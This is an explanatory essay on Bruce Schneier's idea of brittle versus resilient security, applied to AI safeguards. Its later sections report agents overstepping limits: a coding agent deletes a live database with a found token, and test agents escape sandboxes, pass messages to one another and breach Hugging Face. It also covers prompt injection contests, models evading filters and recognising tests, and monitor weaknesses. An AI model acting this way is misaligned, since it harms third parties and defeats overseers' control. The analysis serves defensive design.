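# Bruce Schneier on brittle and resilient systems, and how the principle applies to AI

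## What Schneier means by brittle and resilient, and how to test a system for it

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security writer, known first for the textbook *Applied Cryptography* (1993) and later for his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. By 2015, he had written twelve books and was a fellow at the Berkman Center for Internet and Society at Harvard Law School, according to O'Reilly's *About the Author*.

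In 2002 and 2003, Schneier argued that every security measure eventually fails, so anyone choosing one should ask how it fails as well as how often. A brittle system works until something exceeds its limits, then fails suddenly and widely. A resilient system contains a failure, keeps its main functions going and recovers. Schneier says a system fails badly when one failure spreads and causes additional harm, and fails well when the failure stays small and someone can repair it. He applied the idea to airports, identity cards and computer networks. People who build or regulate AI systems face the same question because the safeguards around those systems also sometimes fail.

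### How cryptography led to the question

Schneier reached this view through his own mistake. In the *Preface* to *Secrets and Lies* (2000), he admits that *Applied Cryptography* had described "a mathematical utopia", with algorithms that would keep secrets safe for millennia. He then worked as a consultant and found that the weak points of real systems were in the hardware, software, networks and people, not the mathematics. A bad password, for example, could make a sound cipher irrelevant.

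In *Homeland Insecurity*, a profile of Schneier for *The Atlantic*, Charles C. Mann (2002) describes a case that shows the problem. In 1999 FBI agents secretly searched the office of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspect in a New Jersey gambling investigation, and found a crucial file under strong encryption. They installed a keystroke logger, which records what a user types, and captured the passphrase without having to break the cipher. Scarfo pleaded guilty in February 2002. His encryption fully protected the file until the agents had the passphrase, and then it gave no protection, with no stage in between when he might have noticed and reacted.

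In *A Personal Message from the Author*, Schneier says that until April 1999 he thought of security as prevention, in which a defender either avoids the threat or loses. He then came to see it as managing risk, with detection and response as important as prevention. That same year he turned his consulting firm into Counterpane Internet Security, whose analysts watched clients' networks for signs of a break-in.

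### The argument of *Beyond Fear*

Schneier devoted a chapter of *Beyond Fear* (2003), "Brittleness Makes for Bad Security", to the idea. He argues that when one part of a brittle system breaks, the rest breaks with it, so minor problems become major ones and major ones become disasters. He ranks resilience as the most important security property a system has.

Many of his examples come from outside computing. Some spiders cut a large insect loose if it might damage the web. Irish farmers in the 1840s had planted only one type of potato, so a single fungus caused a famine. Schneier calls the security counterpart a class break, an attack that works against every copy of a product. He noted one in the June 2002 issue of *Crypto-Gram*. The security of Microsoft's Xbox rested on one secret shared by all the consoles, so whoever broke one had broken them all. Engineers use the broader term common-cause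 failure for one weakness or event that defeats several safeguards at once.

The chapter also contrasts static with dynamic defenses. A car alarm is static because it responds the same way whatever the thief does. That is good enough against thieves who copy old methods but works poorly against thieves who invent new ones, so Schneier wants a defense that can adapt to what they do.

The word "ductile", which often appears in accounts of Schneier's thinking, comes from Mann's summary of it. Ductile metal stretches before it breaks. Mann's summary is that designers often make security as strong as they can, but should make it ductile where possible. Schneier illustrates the difference with car bodies in *Beyond Fear*. If a car is too rigid, the passengers absorb the force of a crash, so a Mercedes engineer invented a section that crumples predictably and absorbs the force instead.

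Graceful degradation, a related engineering term, means losing function step by step under stress instead of all at once. Engineers at Google describe resilience similarly, as services that keep running through an incident, "perhaps in a degraded mode". Schneier still called resilience "the best answer we have right now" in a 2013 essay on large-scale attacks, which The Dish excerpted in *Will Technology Destroy Security?* (2013).

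### Five questions to ask

Schneier published more than one version of his test. In the April 2002 issue of *Crypto-Gram*, he asked what problem a measure solves, how well it solves it, what new problems it adds, what its economic and social costs are, and whether it is worth those costs. The book version, reproduced on the Berkman Klein Center's *Beyond Fear* page, starts with the assets to protect and the risks to them, and includes evaluating how a measure fails as well as how it works. Mann reports a shorter version, in which the second question is what problems the measure causes, "especially when it fails".

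None of these lists has a separate line for the spread of a failure, or for who detects it and responds. Schneier deals with those matters at length elsewhere in the book, however, and adding them gives a test of five questions:

1. What problem does the measure solve?
2. What problems does it cause when it fails?
3. How far does one failure spread?
4. Who notices?
5. Who on the spot can respond?

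An incident at Seattle-Tacoma airport shows how the answers can differ. A couple of months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Mann was checking in there when someone ran through the metal detector and disappeared onto the small subway that links the terminals. The authorities quickly identified the runner as a concession stand worker, but they still emptied all the terminals and screened everyone again, including passengers who had already boarded. Dozens of planes waited, and the delays spread to flights across the country. "The problem with airport security, you know, is that it fails badly," Schneier told Mann.

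The checkpoint is useful because it keeps weapons off aircraft. Its failure spread so far because a person who got past it could mix with everyone the staff had already cleared. The staff saw the runner at once but had no adequate way to contain the breach. Schneier suggested a button near the X-ray machines that would stop the subway, which would have inconvenienced its riders but spared most of the airport. Some European airports have a still better arrangement, with the machines at the departure gates, so that a lapse affects only one group of passengers.

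Schneier also gives an example of a failure that nobody can repair, a stolen thumbprint. In May 2002 two members of Congress, Jim Moran and Tom Davis, proposed driver's licenses with chips holding biometric data, such as fingerprints. They suggested that the same card could be used for banking, Social Security, voter registration and airport identification. Schneier doubted that this would address the threat of terrorism, since the September 11 hijackers had apparently traveled under their own names. He also warned that a thief could tap the victim's credit, open medical records and start the car, because a single credential would control all of them. A bank can issue a new card number, Schneier said, "But this is your thumb—you can't get a new one."

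In the May 2002 issue of *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier described how Tsutomu Matsumoto and his students at Yokohama National University copied fingerprints by molding fake fingers from gelatin, using about $10 worth of supplies. The fakes fooled all eleven commercial fingerprint readers they tried about 80 percent of the time, even when Matsumoto started from a print left on glass.

The thumbprint also does badly on the fourth question. An intruder using Matsumoto's method can wear the clear gelatin over a real finger, and Schneier reports that this works even while guards watch the sensor. Mann thought a reasonably attentive guard would have stopped some similar tricks, which German journalists had used to fool fingerprint and iris scanners. That may be true of a journalist holding up a photograph of an eye, but it is less convincing for clear gelatin on a finger.

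Too many false alarms can also lead guards to ignore a security system. Mann gives the example of Boston's Logan Airport, which about 25 million passengers used in 2001. If face-recognition software wrongly flagged 0.68 percent of them as terrorists, the guards would get as many as 170,000 false alarms, almost 500 a day, and would soon ignore the system. Attackers can also set off false alarms deliberately. Schneier describes Afghan rebels who threw a rabbit over the fence of a Soviet base night after night, until the soldiers tired of the alarms and switched off the sensors.

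### Causes of brittleness and remedies for it

Schneier gives more attention to secrecy than to any other cause of brittleness. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs said that a good cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Schneier generalizes the rule: "The more secrets a system has, the more fragile it is." A cipher's designer can put all the necessary secrets into one key, but airline security has dozens of secrets, including the design of the cockpit door, the screening procedures and the autopilot software, and exposing any one of them can break the system. In the book, he treats secrets as worst when they are hard to change or when a whole system shares them.

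Schneier advises relying on as few secrets as possible and deciding separately which details to publish. He thinks some should stay secret, such as a government's missile guidance algorithms, because enemies could use them and few others would benefit.

Centralization is a second cause, as the thumbprint showed. It tends to create a single point of failure, one part whose failure brings down the whole system. Mann explains that computer networks are often like this because an intruder who gets past the firewall frequently finds everything behind it open. *Beyond Fear* gives an older example, the Iroquois Theater in Chicago. Its owners advertised it as absolutely fireproof because a safety curtain would seal off a burning stage, and they did not bother to install sprinklers. When a fire broke out in December 1903, the curtain caught on a stage light, and about 600 people died. Schneier has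 also blamed economics. In a post listed under *Entries Tagged "resilience"* on Schneier on Security, he writes that companies cut redundancy and recoverability as wasted cost.

His remedies match the causes. The first is to divide a system into small, separate parts, as tourists do when they split their cash between a wallet and a hidden pouch. The second is defense in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that an attack or error has to get past all of them. In 2002 Schneier liked the example of a reinforced cockpit door, because it obstructs a hijacker no matter which earlier check failed.

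The third remedy is to put people at the scene and give them authority to act. An employee with a bandaged finger will never get past a fingerprint reader unless a guard may overrule it. Schneier acknowledges in the June 2002 *Crypto-Gram* that decisions made close to the source are more robust but offer more opportunities for abuse, so oversight is vital. *Beyond Fear, Bruce Schneier* (2004), Robert Slade's review of the book, sums up its view of people as adaptable and resilient "but terrible at detail", so a person who can improvise during an emergency may still miss the one bad bag in a thousand.

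Slade thought security professionals would find little new in the book, and most of these remedies do have precedents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended open designs, locks that need two keys, and as few mechanisms shared between users as possible. Schneier's contribution was mainly to organize such rules around how systems fail and to explain them to people outside the profession.

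### Rare large failures and frequent small ones

A comparison with invented numbers shows why the manner of failure can matter more than its frequency. Suppose that a strong system fails once in 100 years and loses 1,000 units each time, while a weaker one fails once in 10 years and loses 50. Multiplying the yearly chance of failure by the loss gives the expected cost per year:

- strong system: 1/100 × 1,000 = 10 units
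- weaker system: 1/10 × 50 = 5 units

The weaker system fails ten times as often but loses half as much per year on average. If it lost 150 units at each failure, its average loss would be 15 units a year, and the strong system would be the better choice.

The calculation also treats every loss as recoverable. If the owner has only 1,000 units, the first failure of the strong system takes everything. With a 1 percent chance of failure each year, the probability of at least one failure in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. The weaker system would fail five times on average in that period and lose a total of 250 units, with time to rebuild in between. Expected loss therefore understates the case for keeping failures small when the owner could not recover from a large one.

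The estimate of once in 100 years is also doubtful, because no new system has been observed for that long. If the true rate were once in 50 years, the strong system would cost 20 units a year. Attackers can also change the rate. Mann cites a National Research Council study warning that the extra security of biometric cards would increase the economic incentive to counterfeit or steal them.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure

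A designer who accepts that a part will fail still has to choose the state it fails in. A fail-safe device protects people when it fails, as when a fire door unlocks in a power cut. A fail-secure, or fail-closed, device keeps its protection in force, as when a vault stays locked. When a fail-open check fails, the system carries on without it.

Schneier calls failing open "default to insecure". His example is a shop that cannot verify credit cards and accepts them anyway. Seetharaman (2004), describing the chapter in *Book Reviews*, highlights that brittle systems often respond to failure by continuing to function without any security.

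Two reviewers found the chapter unclear on the other two terms, fail-safe and fail-secure. Thomas C. Greene (2004), in *Beyond Fear a Security Primer for Troubled Minds*, had read the passage several times and still could not tell how Schneier distinguished them. Slade complained that Schneier does not stress enough that the two are "frequently in conflict". The terms were already confusing before Schneier used them. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of "fail-safe defaults" is to refuse access unless a rule permits it, which is fail-secure in the terms used here.

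The conflict is clear when a fire cuts the power to an electric lock on a room where staff work among confidential records. A fail-safe lock releases, so the staff escape, but anyone in the corridor can walk in and take the records. If the lock is fail-secure, the records stay protected but the staff cannot get out. At the Iroquois Theater, some exits were locked and others opened only with a small lever that the audience had to find and work.

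An attacker can also trigger the safe state on purpose. A company showed Schneier its network security center, confident that the staff could handle anything. He asked what they would do if an attacker phoned in a bomb threat before attacking the network. Everyone would evacuate, leaving the network unwatched.

Sometimes a better mechanism removes the conflict. A door with a push bar on the inside lets people out and still keeps strangers from coming in. Where no such mechanism exists, the designer has to decide beforehand which loss would be worse.

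## Deciding what an AI system does when it fails

The designer of an electric lock decides whether it locks or unlocks when the power fails. The designer of an AI system has more options, because the system can stop, carry on, switch to a simpler mode or ask a person for help. But while a loss of power is obvious, an AI model often gives a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so nothing may trigger the response the designer chose.

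### Where AI models are brittle

AI models can do well on familiar input and then fail after a change that a person would hardly notice. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, yet image-recognition networks misclassified them. Separately trained networks also misclassified many of the altered pictures, a failure much like Schneier's class break. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known of these "adversarial examples". Their network labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence and, after they added faint noise, "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

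Ordinary variation causes problems too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or sending email rather than only answering. They built the agents on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and gave them 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

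Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The researchers used one agent design per set of tasks, so other designs might do better or worse.

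Hostile input is harder to handle. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules. Attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the model.

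Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers usually cannot. But one template, built on the claim that the model was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which makes it a class break across competing companies' products.

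Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from tests by the security company Gray Swan. On a fixed set of attacks, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. Gray Swan then used an attack program trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, which succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material, the rate fell to 12.80 percent, but the program still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers rarely get to practice on their target. Even so, a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence of how well a model will resist new ones.

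In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection "is impossible in the general case", though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader objected that the paper Schneier relied on does not prove this, and that models with a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. For current models, a designer should assume some attacks will succeed.

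### Checks designed for human error

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) discuss what happens to existing checks when a machine makes the mistakes. They point out that institutions have spent centuries adapting to human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless after doing one task for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Human mistakes also tend to cluster at the edge of what a person knows, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it.

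Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and most agents, make mistakes that are spread more evenly than people's and come with no admission of ignorance. Schneier and Sanders say a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Some common ways of supervising people therefore work less well on models. A manager can reasonably trust a new employee with easy cases after seeing them handle difficult ones, but the same success is weaker evidence that a model will get the easy cases right. A reviewer who looks more closely when a colleague hesitates may get no such cue from a model.

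Schneier and Sanders suggest checking an AI system in ways a person would not tolerate, such as asking it the same question many times in different words and combining the answers. This should catch mistakes that vary from run to run, which Rabanser and colleagues found to be common, but it will miss a mistake the model makes every time.

Their January 2025 account is now somewhat overstated. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate much better than before.

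### Noticing the failure

To decide when to intervene, a designer needs an agent to be more confident on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Confidence that matches the agent's success rate does not guarantee this. If an agent succeeds at 80 percent of its tasks and reports 80 percent confidence every time, its confidence is right on average but cannot be used to identify the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had generally become better at separating successes from failures on the customer service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

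The designer therefore needs signals from outside the model as well. Some are simple, such as a tool returning an error, a payment above a set limit or two runs giving different answers. A separate monitor can also check each action before it takes effect. Asking users to read the agent's logs works less well because, as Dziemian and colleagues note, the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

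The hardest failure to notice is silent degradation, in which the system keeps running while its work gets worse. For example, if a supplier changes the format of a price list, an agent might keep placing orders using the wrong column. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after release, because an agent's databases and tools change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that testers should measure everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result, because its reliability depends on how it acts throughout. Systems that act on the outside world also need tests of how well they recover.

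Designing a system to degrade gracefully also creates the risk that no one will notice when it does. A complete stop gets someone's attention, so a system needs to alert people when it enters a reduced mode.

### Stopping, carrying on, falling back or handing over

When something goes wrong, stopping is the simplest response and the easiest to test, but carrying on keeps the service running. To compare the two, suppose that a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor checks every action and catches all the harmful ones while it is working, but it is down 1 percent of the time.

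- If the system fails open, 100 actions a day go through unchecked, which means one harmful action every ten days.
- If it fails closed, it halts 100 actions a day.
- If 90 percent of actions are reversible and the system lets only those proceed, it halts 10 a day.

Failing open allows an average of one harmful action every 10 days, while failing closed halts 100 actions a day, or 1,000 over the same period. Failing closed is therefore better if one harmful action does more damage than 1,000 halted ones. That is unlikely for an agent that sorts holiday photographs but plausible for one that pays invoices. The mixed policy still allows a harmful action about every 11 days, but someone can undo it.

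The averages don't show how much a single long outage can disrupt. If the whole year's downtime comes at once, it lasts more than three and a half days, and a fail-closed system halts all 36,500 actions in that period, while the mixed policy halts 3,650. The averages also depend on a rate of one harmful action in 1,000, which no longer holds if an attacker crashes the monitor and saves the harmful actions for the outage.

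Falling back to a simpler mode avoids some of the disruption of stopping. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, can answer certain requests to Fable that Anthropic's safety filters block. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that this gives users a far better experience than a refusal. Users are told when the filters have been triggered.

A fallback can be easier to attack than the main system. In the test with the stronger attack program, filters redirected about 64 percent of Fable 5.1's requests to its fallback, the older Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so all the successes came through Opus 4.8. The comparison is imperfect because the filters chose which requests each model received, and the two models did about equally well on the fixed set of attacks. Still, an attacker who can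 trigger the fallback can choose to attack the older model, so the fallback needs to be tested as thoroughly as the main system.

Handing over to a person brings in judgment that the system lacks. Rabanser and colleagues argue that human approval allowed coding assistants to spread despite their imperfect reliability. But people have limited time. Suppose ten reviewers each take a minute per request, so they clear 600 an hour. If the system starts sending 900 an hour, 300 requests are waiting after the first hour and 600 after the second. The reviewers can let the queue grow or approve requests without reading them properly.

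Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced this problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A power failure affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark across about a third of the city. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service until the next evening.

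Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and says they had worked in smaller outages. It does not say how many cars got stuck or for how long.

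Waiting for confirmation is a sensible fail-safe choice for one car at one junction, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. But when many cars waited, they blocked streets that other drivers and emergency vehicles needed. The power cut made the whole fleet send requests to the same reviewers at once, whereas a staffing plan might assume that requests arrive independently.

Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about regional outages, so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This slightly raises the risk at each junction but lowers the risk of blocking the city. During the outage, Waymo had also told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking out of the way is a better safe state than stopping in the road, but a car needs enough working equipment to do it.

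### Limiting what an agent can reach and destroy

All of these responses depend on something or someone noticing the problem in time. Limits on an agent's authority work even if the problem goes unnoticed. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "least privilege" for the rule that each program should have only the access its job requires.

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its database on April 24, 2026 because a credential broke this rule. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, the Cursor tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a string that works like a password) that it found in an unrelated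 file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete anything in the account. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

PocketOS's rules forbade the agent to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but as Crane puts it, written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". When Crane questioned the agent afterward, it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" made the story famous, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because language models can make up plausible explanations for their errors, as Schneier and Sanders warn. The token's permissions are better evidence.

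Crane blames the hosting company, Railway, for tokens with unlimited power. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replying for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Both accounts support the lesson that people under time pressure will grant too much access unless the safe option is also easy.

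Limits also have drawbacks. An agent with too little access keeps stopping to ask for more, which overloads the reviewer again. An agent may also get around a limit that it can alter. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. The limit therefore belongs in the service that carries out the action, where the agent cannot change it.

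Making actions reversible protects against mistakes that stay within the limits. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the interface now allows 48 hours too. Railway also says that one command in its own tool will not delete files when an AI agent runs it. But that block covers only one way of deleting files, and the agent in April had already bypassed the safer route. Abdelwahab's aim of putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible" is close to Schneier's advice to keep failures small and repairable, though Abdelwahab does not mention him.

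Backups need to be out of the agent's reach as well. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so Crane believed that the same command had destroyed both. He restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

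Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Staff also need to know how to restore a backup quickly.

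An undo period helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a customer might not notice for weeks that a rarely used archive is gone. Some actions cannot have an undo period. For example, nobody can take back confidential records once an outsider has read them. A designer should reserve the reviewers' time for such actions.

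## Layering safeguards around an AI system and checking that they fail separately

A narrow credential, an undo period and a human reviewer will each fail some of the time, so developers combine them, as Schneier's advice on defense in depth recommends. A company that offers an AI model to the public usually relies on six layers:

- Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to its instructions.
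- Input and output filters, often smaller models, block dangerous requests that the main model would have answered and dangerous answers it has already written.
- Limits on access keep a misbehaving model away from files, networks and accounts it does not need.
- Monitoring looks for harm that builds up over many steps or many accounts, which a filter judging one message would miss.
- Human reviewers catch actions that the rules allow but that are wrong in the case at hand.
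- Incident response deals with whatever gets through. Staff stop the system, repair the damage and warn the people affected.

### How a shared weakness changes the numbers

If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss an attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of all attacks defeat every layer, perhaps because the layers all use the same underlying model. Each layer still misses 10 percent overall. Out of 1,000 attacks:

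1. The common weakness lets 50 attacks past all three layers.
2. Each layer misses 100 attacks in total, so it misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3 percent.
3. If those other misses are independent, the number that gets past all three layers is 950 × 0.053³, or about 0.14.
4. The total is therefore about 50 in 1,000.

That is 50 times as many as before, although each layer scores the same when tested alone. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut the figure to 1 in 10,000 if all four failed independently, but about 50 in 1,000 would still get through if it shared the common weakness.

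A tester can detect the problem by running the same attacks against every layer and counting how many of the 100 attacks that the first layer missed also get past the second. If the layers are independent, about 10 should get past. In the example with a shared weakness, about 53 do.

Even a careful measurement goes out of date, because attackers repeat what works. Once they know about the common weakness, they may exploit it in half of all attacks instead of 5 percent, and then half get through.

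### Evidence on whether safeguards fail separately

Many filters and monitors are language models, so it matters whether such models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. Larger and more accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them.

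Buying a monitor from a second supplier may therefore add less protection than a developer expects. But Kim and colleagues did not test attacks, and badly worded questions may explain some of the agreement, so the 60 percent figure does not measure how often two filters would miss the same attack.

Alignment techniques are the methods developers use to make a model pursue the goals they intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai checked seven of them against seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. They relied on argument rather than experiments. They point out that if every technique failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection.

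Two layers could fail for the same reason if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. It could do well in training and then pass the checks before release. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

For *STACK* (2025), Ian McKenzie and colleagues put filters on a model's input and output and tried existing attacks on the system. None succeeded on their set of the most dangerous requests. They then designed an attack for layered filters, and it succeeded 71 percent of the time. A version prepared without access to the target system succeeded 33 percent of the time, which suggests that separately built systems shared weaknesses.

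Layered safeguards make attacks harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time they needed to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Seven hours of expert work will deter a casual user but probably not a well-funded group. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that layering makes systems more robust, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output.

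### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were meant to have no internet access.

OpenAI ran these tests without several layers that protect its public products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the missing layers as the safety filters, the standing instructions given to the model and a second model that reviews risky actions. The monitors that read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, were not running either. There was a reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, since it would have spoiled a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that observes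 without intervening would not have affected the result.

The remaining layers were the sandbox, the network controls, general cybersecurity alerts and the staff on call. The sandbox had one deliberate opening, an internal service called Artifactory that supplied software packages. Agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, so what one agent discovered was soon available to agents in other test runs. This made the shared service a common cause of failure for sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

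The agents were looking for solutions to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Between July 10 and 13, the agents used login credentials they had found online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on dozens of its servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories.

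People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this much earlier. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on July 4, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, closed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7. The leaders of that response did not understand the message board's significance. By July 8, agents were online again.

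PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's statement that Hugging Face's own security team and agents detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on July 20, a day after a new alert, and said so publicly on July 21.

On July 19, after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

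Judged by Schneier's questions, this arrangement had both sound and bad parts. The test had a good purpose, since a company needs to know what a model can do before releasing it. But when isolation failed, another company was harmed, and the shared service let one failure spread across many test runs. OpenAI's alarms went off, but nobody put the signs together. The staff on the spot could have stopped a run on June 27, two weeks before the breach, but let it continue.

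OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had made the monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a new kind. An earlier alert also would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

### What OpenAI changed

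In August, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It also began running risky code in more strongly isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They therefore have to justify continuing a run rather than pausing it, which is the opposite of what happened on June 27.

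The monitors also have a weakness. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. Network alarms help because they respond to what an agent does, regardless of what it writes.

The new arrangements soon faced a real failure on September 20, when an agent in training got through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection had improved from weeks to minutes, but the response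 took about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out four layers: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment and filters matter more once the public can use a model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection.

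The halt system, Control Room, addresses the slow stop in September. It covers every research job that runs a model, and OpenAI's *Control Room* says it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher writing a working stop function. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops, which makes it fail-secure.

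The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. If an alert again took 12 minutes and staff used their full 30 minutes, an agent would be online for about 43 minutes. A working automatic stop would cut this to about 13 minutes. OpenAI says it now has an automatic stop for any model that the monitors detect reaching the internet, so the reliability of that trigger matters more than making the halt a few seconds faster.

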